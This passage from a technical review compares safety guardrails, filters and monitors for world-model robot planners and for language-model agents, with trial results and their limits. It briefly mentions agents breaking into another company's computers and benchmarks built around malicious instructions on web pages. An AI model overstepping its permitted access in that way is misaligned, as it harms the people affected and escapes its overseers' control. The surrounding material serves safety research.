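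The guarantee is also modest. The team allowed a failure rate of 10 per cent in Reacher and Cube and 40 per cent in Rope, so the Rope guarantee is at best a 60 per cent probability that the states stay inside the tube. Each guarantee covers one plan of 5 or 10 steps, whereas the recorded tasks last up to 100. If ten plans in a row each had an independent 90 per cent chance of staying inside the tube, all ten would do so only 35 per cent of the time. The proof also treats the learned model as linear close to the plan and includes no margin for the error from ignoring its curvature. Younger limits that error by restricting the curvature of the networks.

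In the trials, SLS² did much better than its guarantee, with no violations in Rope and two in Cube. The evidence for its safety therefore comes more from those trials than from the proof.

Two further conditions limit which rules SLS² can enforce. Someone must be able to label violations, which is easy in a simulator that can render a forbidden position on demand. For a rule against touching people with a knife, the designers would need staged or synthetic images of violations, and the classifier trained on them would have to work on real images.

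The violation must also be visible in a single image. The planner's state includes speed, but the classifier reads only the part that comes from the current image, so SLS² as tested can't enforce a speed limit near people. Giving the classifier the whole state might fix that. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) notes that an image can also leave an object's mass or friction uncertain, so rules about grip force or heavy loads would need other sensors or a test push.

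### Stating the rule in physical units

JEPA-Shield judges safety with geometric rules rather than in the latent space. Kim and colleagues froze a LeWM and trained two networks that take its latent states as input. One converts predicted latent states into the vehicle's position and heading, and the other marks the unsafe areas in the current image. Designers can then write rules as ordinary geometry, such as keeping the vehicle's outline clear of obstacles.

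The team calibrated whole trajectories instead of single steps. They scaled the errors so that distant steps don't dominate, took the largest error in each held-out trajectory, and applied conformal prediction to those maxima. The resulting bound covers the whole plan, so they didn't have to divide the failure probability among its steps. The planner keeps the opening part of a candidate only if the vehicle could still stop safely afterwards. It also checks the final plan, which is an average of candidates, as in V-JEPA 2-AC.

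The simulated tasks were parking a car, parking a tractor with a trailer, and parking in a photorealistic scene. The planner succeeded in 84, 82 and 99 per cent of trials, with no violations in any of the 288 trials. In the trailer task, the same planner without the shield succeeded in 60 per cent of trials and broke a rule in 34 per cent. The shield therefore improved both safety and success in this task, whereas in Rope the constraint lowered SLS²'s success rate. Zero violations in 288 trials is still consistent with a true violation rate of a little over 1 per cent.

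This result depends on the method's assumptions that obstacles don't move during the plan and that the vehicle has a safe way to stop at the start. A parking vehicle can usually just brake, but simply stopping isn't a safe option for a car on a motorway or a robot arm holding a full pan over a child.

### When the latent state leaves out what the rule needs

All these methods read safety from a latent state, so they fail if the encoder has dropped the relevant information. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*. In their simulation, a white ball bounces around by itself, and the agent has to steer a red ball to a target without a collision. They trained LeWM on this scene and then trained small networks to read each ball's position from LeWM's latent states.

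The correlation between the true and recovered positions was 0.9999 for the white ball but only 0.06 for the red ball, which the agent controls. LeWM had learned to leave the red ball's position out of its latent states. SIGReg, the training term that prevents collapse, didn't prevent this, because the latent states still varied with the white ball. The team calls this "physical representation laziness", meaning that the encoder keeps only information that helps lower its prediction error.

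In the planners described earlier, the latent state often contained the right information, but the distance formula made little use of it. Here the latent state lacked the information, so no cost function computed from that state could recover it. Planning succeeded in 1 per cent of trials.

The team fixed this by giving the encoder an extra training task, in which a small network predicted each object's position from the latent state, using the boxes around the objects as targets. The correlation for the red ball rose to 0.9998, and planning success over four steps to 92 per cent. The simulator supplied the boxes, though the team also shows that existing vision models can draw them without human labels.

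Such training protects only what the designers think to include. In OGBench Cube, the benchmark used to test SLS² with a height limit, networks could read the cube's location from LeWM's latent states almost perfectly but could not read its rotation at all. The correlation for rotation was still zero after training with boxes, which don't record rotation. This hardly matters for a cube, and the SLS² trials counted only its position. But a planner could not enforce a rule that a knife's blade must point away from people if its latent states lacked the knife's rotation.

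Calibration can expose a gap of this kind, but only if the designers have labelled examples. Suppose the latent state contains no information about the blade's direction. Safe and unsafe images then get similar scores, so a threshold that rejects 90 per cent of the unsafe images also rejects about 90 per cent of the safe ones. The robot would refuse most plans, and its designers would notice that something was wrong.

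### A collision penalty, with and without

Zhu and colleagues also ran a small experiment that resembles LeCun's proposal more closely than SLS² does. They kept the extra network after training and used it to read the predicted position of every ball at every step. For each step and each other ball, the planner's cost gained a penalty:

penalty = λ × max(0, 2r − distance)²

where r is the radius of a ball and λ is the weight. The penalty is zero unless the model predicts that two balls overlap. The formula is a fixed rule that a person wrote, it applies along the whole predicted path, and the planner adds it to the task cost. The figures below are for models trained on 50,000 episodes.

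| Other balls | Collisions, no penalty | Collisions, with penalty | Success, no penalty | Success, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 1.0% | 95.1% | 97.9% |
| 3 | 14.0% | 7.1% | 63.6% | 66.2% |
| 5 | 20.2% | 9.4% | 63.7% | 65.3% |

The penalty prevented between half and three-quarters of the collisions without lowering success, although the controlled ball ended slightly farther from its target on average. With five other balls, almost one trial in ten still ended in a collision.

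Either a low weight or a wrong prediction could explain those remaining collisions. The team could tell which by checking the predicted penalty of each plan that led to a collision. A positive penalty would suggest that the weight was too low, and a penalty of zero would suggest that the model failed to predict the collision.

### How much of the guardrail claim this supports

These experiments provide the first direct support for the second and third statements in the guardrail claim, that the guardrail cost detects real violations and that the world model predicts them. The support is limited to simulated tasks with rules about position or shape, where the training data or labels single out what each rule depends on. In the Cube trials, a constraint on the predicted outcome was nearly useless until the planner also allowed for the model's error, a condition that LeCun's slides don't mention.

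All three guardrails also depend on trained networks. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to involve no learning, but SLS²'s guardrail is a trained classifier. JEPA-Shield and the collision penalty are closer to his description because people wrote their rules, but trained networks supply the positions those rules apply to. Designers can freeze such networks after training so that they don't change during use. The guardrail is still only as good as its training, which is LeCun's objection to fine-tuned language models. The advantage over fine-tuning is that engineers can test a classifier for one rule separately, on thousands of labelled images, before the robot moves.

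The fourth statement, that safety holds with more search and longer horizons, remains almost untested. Younger's comparison comes closest to testing it. The planners that drew 128 times as many samples were no safer, but they also used a different search method. None of these teams reports violation rates for one planner and one guardrail as the number of samples grows. SLS² would be a good candidate for such a test because it assumes that planned movements resemble recorded ones, and that assumption is most likely to fail under a larger search.

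## Can a separate safety filter stop a planner's unsafe actions?

A safety filter leaves the planner's cost function unchanged and replaces only the actions it classifies as unsafe. The same filter can therefore check actions from a planner, a trained policy or a person steering the robot. In classical control theory, engineers know the equations of motion and can write the forbidden region as a formula. Several teams have now built filters that get both from a learned world model.

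### How a latent safety filter works

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, designed a filter for failures that are easy to see but hard to describe in a formula, such as spilling an open bag of sweets. It has three parts:

1. *A failure set.* People label recorded images as safe or failed. A small network learns to give each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is positive for safe states and negative for failures. The failure set consists of all latent states with a negative margin.
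2. *A value function.* V(z) says whether the robot can still avoid failure. If the robot has just yanked the bag up by its closed end, the sweets may still be inside although nothing can keep them there. The margin is then positive but V is already negative.
3. *A fallback action.* This is the action that leads to the state with the highest V.

The value function satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

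V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

Here z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a. The maximum represents the robot taking the safest available action now and at every later step. The minimum selects the lower of the present margin and the best achievable future margin. V(z) is therefore the lowest margin the robot will encounter if it does everything it can to stay safe. Unlike a sum of rewards, a minimum doesn't allow high margins at some steps to offset a low margin at another.

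Suppose the current margin is 0.8, pulling harder leads to a state with V = −0.5, and lowering the bag leads to one with V = 0.3. The current state then has V = min{0.8, 0.3} = 0.3, so the robot can still prevent a spill. If the best action led to a state with V = −0.2, the current state's V would also be −0.2 and the spill would be inevitable.

A latent state has too many dimensions for an exact solution, so the team trains V by reinforcement learning inside the world model. For this, they use a discounted version,

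V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

with γ slightly below 1, which guarantees a unique solution. When the robot runs, the filter allows an action if V(z′) is above a small positive threshold and otherwise executes the fallback.

A guardrail cost covers only states within the planning horizon, while V also accounts for what happens afterwards. This would help a planner such as V-JEPA 2-AC, which planned only one action ahead in its published trials. The drawback is that V is learned. It plays much the same role as the trainable critic in LeCun's 2022 architecture.

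### Falling blocks and spilled Skittles

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. They chose 250 starting states from which a perfect controller could keep the car safe. The filter's fallback policy, working from images, kept the car safe in 240 cases, compared with 246 for a policy given the car's true position.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a ban on contact wouldn't have worked. In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier flagged the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

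The arm's original policy, trained using Dreamer with a penalty for knocking blocks over, still knocked them over in 36 per cent of 50 trials. The filter reduced this to 20 per cent and raised safe completion from 64 to 80 per cent. With 50 trials each, the drop in violations could be due to chance. A rival filter that estimated the risk of failure reduced violations to 22 per cent, but only with a threshold so strict that the arm left the task unfinished in 70 per cent of trials.

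The team then tested the filter on a real Franka arm with an open bag of Skittles, using DINO-WM as the world model. They trained DINO-WM on 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed the arm picking up the bag and spilling Skittles. To produce a policy that spilled often, they trained it on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed from inside. When the bag was open, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one Skittle fell out. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, although 4 in 15 is compatible with a true rate of about 8 to 55 per cent. The filter didn't interfere with a well-trained policy, which spilled a single Skittle in 15 trials both with and without it.

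The same filter worked with bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M bags, which are stiffer than Skittles bags. Nakamura's team suspects that the encoder recognised the similar appearance but the world model had never learned how a stiffer bag moves. This failure is in one respect worse than failing on anything unfamiliar, because the bags looked familiar enough for the filter to seem applicable.

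### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

A world model can also fail to predict a danger. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows a simulated car driving into a forbidden area that was missing from the training data. The model predicts that the car will suddenly reappear somewhere safe, so the filter doesn't detect the danger. The fallback can make such errors worse because it selects the action with the highest V, which may be one whose safety the model overestimates.

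Their filter, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state. Where training data are plentiful, the networks agree, and where data are scarce, they tend to disagree. UNISafe uses a measure of this disagreement, u, that separates missing knowledge from ordinary randomness, and replaces the margin with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is the highest disagreement the filter tolerates and κ is a scaling factor. If u exceeds ε, the new margin is negative and the filter treats the state as a failure. The value function then steers the robot away from situations that the model doesn't understand as well as from known failures.

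The team sets ε by conformal prediction, using only familiar recordings. The resulting guarantee limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar transition for an unfamiliar one, but not how many dangers it misses.

In a simulated test, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without letting the top block fall off the bottom one. The table shows results from 1,000 starting positions. The last row is a version of UNISafe that doesn't separate missing knowledge from randomness.

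| Filter | Failed | Completed safely | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, total uncertainty | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but it overrode more than a third of the policy's actions. Seo and colleagues also trained a filter only on successful runs, so it had to treat every failure as unfamiliar. With this filter, 28 per cent of trials failed, hardly better than with the original filter. Recorded accidents therefore still helped, which is a problem for any rule about injuring people, because the recordings would have to show injuries.

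Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a real Franka arm playing Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a tower and place them on top. They replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse, and it collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the original filter. They note that a model can also be wrong in familiar situations, where its networks may all make the same wrong prediction.

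### A picture of the forbidden outcome

Each of these filters learns one rule in training, and a new rule requires a new value function. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply the rule while the robot is running, as an image of the outcome to avoid. The filter keeps the robot's latent state from becoming too similar to the image's latent state. Training treats any recorded image as a possible forbidden outcome, so one value function learns to handle many rules.

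Before comparing the world model's latent states, the system uses an additional network, the projector, to convert them so that similar vectors should indicate similar failures. Conformal prediction then sets the similarity threshold at which a state counts as a violation.

The team tested the filter on the simulated car with 50 different forbidden images, counting a state as unsafe if the car could no longer avoid the forbidden position.

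| Filter | Unsafe states passed as safe | Stayed safe with the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule | 4.1% | 90.8% |
| AnySafe | 8.2% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 48.0% | 83.6% |

Similarity to the image identified about 92 per cent of the unsafe states with the projector, but the filter missed nearly half of them without it. A guardrail that uses raw latent similarity has the same weakness as the goal-image planners, where latent distance often predicted physical distance poorly.

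The projector learned from the car's true positions, so the filter in effect measured how close the car was to the position in the picture. That is sensible for a rule about places, but a picture of a burnt hand could mean "keep away from this spot", "don't touch the stove" or "don't hurt anyone", and the projector's training determines which of these the filter enforces.

In the hardware test, a Franka arm swept chocolates across a table with a brush. The team trained the projector on 300 recordings labelled with the objects' positions in the image, then replayed 30 sweeps that headed for a forbidden region. With AnySafe, the objects came closer to the region than allowed in less than 2 per cent of recorded states. This figure measures the share of states rather than trials, so a trial with one brief intrusion would add little to it. AnySafe also handled a forbidden region between two others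 for which the team had trained fixed filters. None of the fixed filters detected the region in between.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that the forbidden image resembles something in the world model's training data. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) aims to express the rules in language instead of images.

### Why a filter refuses safe actions

Lowering any filter's tolerance for danger makes it miss fewer dangers but refuse more safe actions. The number of safe actions it has to refuse depends partly on the latent state. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) group similar latent states and actions into cells and calculate the share of safe cases that are in a cell with at least one dangerous case. They call this share the overlap. If 20 of 100 safe cases share a cell with a dangerous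 case, a filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse at least those 20 to catch every recorded danger.

A better classifier can sometimes separate cases within a cell, but not when the encoder has mapped a safe state and a dangerous one to exactly the same latent state.

Mootz and colleagues compared three designs on a simulated task in which a ball had to get past a block. One trained a classifier on the unchanged world model, another added safety labels to the world model's own training, and a third used a separate encoder trained only to recognise danger. With the same planner and the same permitted miss rate, the separate encoder had the lowest overlap, refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. This raises a concern about computing task cost and guardrail cost from the same latent state, because the features that help with prediction may not be the ones that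 reveal danger. A separate encoder still can't recover information the camera didn't record.

### Checking physical geometry

JEPA-Shield, which had no violations in its simulated parking trials, checks predicted positions against geometric rules instead of judging safety in the latent space.

Kim and colleagues also tested a planner that is closer to a weighted guardrail cost. A small network estimated the vehicle's clearance from obstacles from LeWM's predicted latent states, and the planner added a large penalty whenever the estimate was negative. This planner broke a rule in 37 per cent of car trials, 42 per cent of trailer trials and 13 per cent of trials in the photorealistic scene. In one trial, the trailer folded against the tractor after 5.7 seconds. JEPA-Shield parked in the same situation by reversing and then pulling forward.

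A large penalty weight was not enough to prevent every violation. The team didn't test this planner without the penalty, so the results don't show how many violations it prevented. Kim's team points out that the clearance estimate contains the errors of both the world model and the added network.

Checking geometry alone wasn't enough either. Violations returned in the car and trailer tasks when the team removed the shield's allowance for prediction error. Uncertainty about the angle between tractor and trailer matters a great deal, because a small error can put the back of the trailer into a neighbouring vehicle.

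Another baseline is relevant to LeCun's contrast between planning and training. The team fine-tuned Nvidia's GR00T, a large model that turns images and a goal into robot actions, on the parking data. It succeeded in every car trial that repeated a training episode but in only 16 per cent of new trials, and it broke a rule in 77 per cent of the new ones. The shielded planner did far better in unfamiliar parking spaces, as LeCun would predict. But both systems were tested in the same type of simulated car park they were trained in, so the comparison provides little evidence about wholly new surroundings.

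JEPA-Shield's probability guarantee covers errors in predicted motion but not errors in the map of unsafe areas, which a trained network produces from the current image. If that network fails to detect a bollard, the shield can approve a path through it.

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, go further and keep all learned components out of the final check. In this framework from a Chinese robotics company, other systems propose up to 16 short action sequences, and a JEPA predicts each one's progress and collision risk, then ranks them. A calibration loss used in training is meant to make a predicted risk of 70 per cent correspond to a collision about 70 per cent of the time.

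A fixed shield then removes every sequence that fails any of eight checks, including those for collisions, joint limits, speed, stability and stopping distance. If no sequence remains, the robot stops, backs up, searches again or asks a person for help. The learned ranking can't bring back a rejected sequence. Zhong and colleagues tested each version of the framework in 600 simulated episodes on ten long robot-arm tasks.

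| Version | Success | Collision | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal, no checks | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| Fixed shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| Learned ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| Random choice, with shield | 31% | 7% | 22% |
| Learned ranking and shield | 62% | 3% | 9% |

The shield prevented most of the collisions. Adding the learned ranking to the shield raised success by 7 points, while collisions fell from 4 to 3 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The ranking alone halved collisions, so the latent predictions contained useful information about danger.

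Every version with the shield still had collisions, and choosing randomly among approved sequences caused more of them than choosing well. The shield must therefore have approved some dangerous actions. The paper's guarantee is only that each executed action passes the eight checks. The checks don't cover a glass door that the depth sensor misses, or a person who steps into the way after the check.

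The paper's figures for the collision predictor itself are hard to interpret. Zhong and colleagues say they set every method's threshold to catch 90 per cent of collisions in the validation data. Random guessing should then have missed about 10 per cent of collisions in the test data, but the paper reports that it missed 88 per cent. The collision rates in the table don't depend on that calculation.

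### Is a filter evidence for the guardrail claim?

The filter experiments meet several conditions of a proper guardrail test. The experimenters ran the same policy with and without the filter, started from policies that often broke the rule, and counted what happened when the robot acted. The Skittles trials also showed a measured drop in violations on a real robot, which the experiments with constraints inside the planner did not. These trials support the claims that a rule applied to latent states can recognise real failures and that a world model can predict them, at least for one kind of failure and similar bags.

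Separate safety filters do not support the claim that an agent will behave safely because its objective includes a guardrail. When a filter blocks an action, the planner's cost function still ranks that action first, and the planner may propose it again at the next step. A planner with the rule in its objective could look for another route. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter intervenes at the last moment and steers as far from danger as possible, without regard to the task. This may be one reason UNISafe left more tasks unfinished. JEPA-Shield is an exception because it checks candidates during the search as well as the final plan, which makes it closer to a hard constraint.

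The hardware trials also didn't test the filter with a planner. The actions came from people, imitation policies and recordings, none of which search for plans with a low predicted cost. Such a search might be less dangerous with a filter than with a guardrail cost, since the planner has no access to the filter's value function and can't optimise against it. But if the planner and filter use the same world model, a plan that scores well because the model fails to predict a collision will be rated safe by the filter for the same reason. This is an argument for the separate encoder in Mootz's comparison.

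LeCun's proposal allows guardrails that don't use latent distances. "Don't run people over" is naturally a rule about positions, and JEPA-Shield's rules are easier to inspect than a classifier, which engineers can test but not read. Still, Kim's and Zhong's teams both chose not to rely on latent costs alone, and Zhong's team states outright that its JEPA provides no safety guarantee. This approach works for parking and collisions, where engineers can write the rule as geometry. For spills and toppling blocks, the filters had to learn the rule from labelled images, and the robots still failed in 20 to 27 per cent of trials.

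## Do predictive guardrails work for agents that act through text?

The safety rules in the robot experiments concerned physical events such as collisions, spills and falling blocks. But many harms in the guardrail debate aren't physical, such as an agent publishing private data, overspending someone's money or breaking into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. The evidence on predicting these harms comes from language-model agents, which write commands that other software carries out.

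Language-model agents differ from the planner LeCun proposes, which executes the action with the lowest predicted cost. A language-model agent writes its next action because training made that text likely, and a separate guardrail model checks the action before it is executed. Tests of these guardrails can show whether predicting consequences helps prevent harm by such agents, but not whether an agent built around explicit costs would be safe.

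### Predicting consequences in words

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of delayed harm. An agent setting up a programming project upgrades the computer's own copy of Python. The project now runs, but other programs that relied on the old version break, and the owner may have to reinstall the system.

The guardrail from Chen's team uses a second language model as its world model. This model reads a description of the screen, the proposed action, the recent steps and a list of written safety rules. It describes the action's immediate effects and how they may affect the rest of the task, then lists the rules the action would break. A fixed formula turns that list into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent receives the explanation and has to revise its action and plan. The team avoided simulating several steps in a row because it considers such predictions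 unreliable when screens change or attackers interfere.

SafePred raised compliance with the rules from 87 to 99 per cent on OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks, and from 55 to 98 per cent on WASP, where web pages contain malicious instructions. The agent also completed more tasks on both.

There is less evidence on delayed harm. The reported percentages imply that 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks carried long-term risks, and that the unguarded agent broke a rule in only three of those. SafePred prevented all three violations, while there were still three with a guardrail that judged only the present state. The paper's results imply that the agent with SafePred succeeded on about 25 per cent of the 44 tasks, compared with 23 per cent without a guardrail. The paper gives 35 per cent for these tasks, but that is the figure for all 100.

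### Giving predictions a larger role

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared three ways of using predictions like SafePred's:

- *No prediction.* The agent acts on its own judgement.
- *Advice.* The agent may ask the world model about an action, and may ignore the answer.
- *Gate.* The world model checks proposed actions. If it blocks one, the agent has to propose another, which it checks again.

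The team used two benchmarks. HarnessAudit simulates digital work with limits on tools, files and information flow, and its safety score falls when an agent oversteps them. IS-Bench simulates household tasks, and its safety score in the table is the share of trials that the agent completed with confirmed safety. All scores run from 0 to 100, and each model served as both agent and world model.

| Benchmark | Model | Safety: none | Safety: advice | Safety: gate | Completion: none | Completion: advice | Completion: gate |
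|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessAudit | Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| HarnessAudit | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| HarnessAudit | GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| HarnessAudit | GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |
| IS-Bench | Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
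| IS-Bench | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 | 96.2 | 96.8 | 92.6 |
| IS-Bench | GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 | 98.7 | 96.6 | 94.2 |
| IS-Bench | GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 94.0 |

Zhao's team concludes that giving predictions a larger role doesn't steadily improve safety. Advice lowered the HarnessAudit safety score for two models, and the gate improved the IS-Bench result only for Gemini. But on HarnessAudit the gate raised all four models' safety scores by 3 to 10 points, a better result than the paper's title suggests. The gate used about six times as many tokens (units of text) as the unguarded agent on HarnessAudit and three times as many on IS-Bench.

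Some of the differences may be noise. On IS-Bench, GPT-5.6 Terra never asked for advice, yet its safe completions fell from 27.5 to 22.0 per cent when advice was available. The content of the predictions can't explain that drop, so smaller differences on this benchmark are weak evidence. Qwen did worse with advice on HarnessAudit, and that result looks more reliable because it recurred when Gemini and then DeepSeek replaced the original world model.

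Even accurate predictions may not help an agent that is free to ignore them. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents try out actions in an exact copy of their environment before taking them (*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*). The tasks were games, navigation and robot manipulation, not safety tests. Some models used the copy in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Apart from the GPT-5 family, most models did worse on average with the copy than without it.

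### How well do the models predict risk?

Zhao's team also tested the predictions separately from the agents. The team gave seven models the beginning of a recorded run and the next proposed action, and had them predict whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. The test covered six actions on HarnessAudit and three on IS-Bench.

Overall accuracy is misleading here. If 10 of 100 actions are risky, a model that never gives a warning is right 90 per cent of the time but misses every risk. Recall, the share of risky actions that a model flags, is more informative. For several models, recall fell sharply after the first action while accuracy stayed about the same. However, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to predict how agents' environments change, kept fairly steady recall when it judged the later action directly.

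Predicting step by step, as latent planners do, was not consistently better than judging a later action directly. For Qwen3.5-27B on the sixth action, with the full rules available, step-by-step prediction was more accurate overall than direct judgment but caught fewer risks.

The fall in recall probably overstates the problem for a latent planner. Zhao's models had to predict the agent's next actions as well as their results. A latent planner gives its world model the whole action sequence, so the model only has to predict the result.

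### Do agents act on the content of a prediction?

To find out whether the content mattered, Zhao and colleagues altered the gate's feedback. These are Qwen3.5-27B's scores on HarnessAudit:

| Feedback | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text in place of the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Prediction reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
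| Result of trying the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The team infers that safety gains can persist when predictions are corrupted. The result with unrelated text is weak evidence for this, because the guardrail kept its judgement of whether the action was risky and lost only the explanation. Without the explanation, the agent completed fewer tasks. Reversing the predictions made the guardrail block actions it had judged harmless, so the agent accomplished little and had few chances to break a rule.

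In the sandbox version, the guardrail ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and returned the result. This didn't help Qwen or GLM, but it raised Gemini's safety score from 72 to 82 without reducing completion. Correct information about one action can make an agent safer, but it doesn't cover the actions that follow.

In one household run, the guardrail allowed an action it had earlier blocked, although the danger hadn't changed. The agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked this and recommended switching off the strip, which turned out to be impossible in the simulation. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, partly because pouring was "the core task primitive". The agent poured, and the run failed its safety check. LeCun's design keeps the guardrail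 cost separate from the task cost, which should prevent this particular error, where the importance of the task affects the risk estimate.

### Training the predictor to recognise danger

Zhao's world models were general-purpose models following instructions. Guardrails trained to predict danger have done better. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to summarise the likely outcome of an agent's run and to judge whether the run is safe. A summary earned a higher reward for matching the recorded continuation and for leading to a correct judgement.

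On LPS-Bench, a set of long computer tasks, the rate of unsafe outcomes was 84 per cent without a guardrail and 7.5 per cent with this one. It was 21 per cent for a version without forecasting and 48 per cent for a version trained on the two tasks separately. Giving the judge the true future lowered the rate only to 5.3 per cent, so the forecasts already contained most of the useful information. But the training runs were simulated, and another language model labelled them.

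*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the guardrail closest to a latent planner. It adapts ideas from DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 to text. A frozen language model turns observations and actions into vectors, and a small recurrent network predicts the latent state that a proposed action will lead to. From that state, DreamGuard estimates the risk of immediate harm and the risk that the run is heading towards harm. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds.

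On the benchmark that supplied its training data, DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful action in 96 per cent of unsafe runs and raised a false alarm in 4 per cent of safe ones. The false-alarm rate is consistent with a test set of only 27 safe runs. When Lin's team tested SafePred on the same benchmark, it caught only 37 per cent of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 44 per cent of safe ones.

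Lin and colleagues set DreamGuard's thresholds by conformal prediction on safe runs, which limits false alarms but not missed dangers. That limit can fail when new cases aren't exchangeable with the calibration data. With the same thresholds on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool use under attack, false alarms rose to 29 per cent. On a third benchmark, DreamGuard interrupted 35 per cent of unsafe runs in time, but only 10 per cent without the training stage that uses danger labels. As in Mootz's comparison of robot filters, training a model to predict wasn't enough for it to detect danger.

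### ReGuard and long-term consequences

DreamGuard blocks an action but doesn't offer a replacement, and refusing to act can itself be dangerous. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces ReGuard, which detects danger and supplies a safer action. ReGuard applies the value function of the robot safety filters to a language model.

In the main test, the model reads a text description of a simulated car's position and chooses to steer left, right or straight ahead. The car moves at constant speed past two obstacles. Pandya's team used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1 billion parameters to estimate the value of each action a. Leaving out the discount used in training, the value is

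Q(z, a) = min{ ℓ(s′), max{ g(s′), maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′) } }

z is the model's representation of the text it has read, and s′ and z′ are the car's state and the model's representation after the action. The margin ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge and becomes negative after a crash. The margin g is positive once the car has reached its goal. Q is therefore positive only if the car can reach the goal without crashing first. ReGuard learns a single number that summarises the states in between instead of predicting them.

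| Driver | How it learned | Reached goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged guardrail | Long-term outcomes, with access to the car's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Copy of the privileged guardrail | That guardrail's choice of action | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | Long-term outcomes, from text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on opinions | A language model's opinion of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
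| GPT-5, minimal thinking | No training on this task | 39.5% | 59.4% |

Each system drove by itself in these trials, so the figures measure ReGuard's recovery actions, not its ability to correct another agent. GPT-5 is a weak comparison because it had no training on the task and little time to reason. The model trained on opinions is a better one because it started from the same small language model as ReGuard. Its teacher judged each action from the text alone and often got the later consequences wrong, whereas ReGuard learned from the simulator, where a crash lowers the value of the earlier actions that made it unavoidable. The copy did slightly better than ReGuard, which suggests that labels for single actions are enough if they already account for long-term consequences.

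Long-term training also teaches a guardrail when to step in. The simulated car moves 5 metres per step and has a turning radius of 12 metres, and the obstacles have a radius of 10 metres. A car heading for the centre of an obstacle must start turning at least

√((12 + 10)² − 12²) − 10 ≈ 8.4 metres

from its edge. At 7 metres, a monitor that looks one step ahead sees no crash, but no steering can prevent one any more.

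Pandya and colleagues found this problem when they combined a one-step monitor with the copy of the privileged guardrail. The copy drove well alone, but it barely helped other agents because the monitor activated it too late. ReGuard, which learned detection and recovery together, had the highest success rate with all three agents the team tested. Its monitor still underestimated the danger, flagging as unsafe only 56 per cent of the actions from which ReGuard later failed to recover.

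ReGuard's one test of a non-physical harm used only eight online shopping carts. The agent could remove up to five items from each cart to keep the total below $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven carts, compared with five for the same model before training. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without any special training.

### What carries over to latent planners

Planners mostly avoid the problem of ignored advice, because their predictions determine which action they choose. The poor results with advice therefore favour LeCun's idea of building the rule into the choice of action. But a planner relies on its predictions just as much when they are wrong.

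ReGuard's lesson about timing does apply to planners, because one that looks only one or two actions ahead can recognise danger too late, as the one-step monitor did. ReGuard learned to recognise danger earlier from crashes in a simulator, but Pandya's team names the lack of reliable simulators as an open problem for many other kinds of agent. Like most of the robot filters, ReGuard also learned only one fixed rule.

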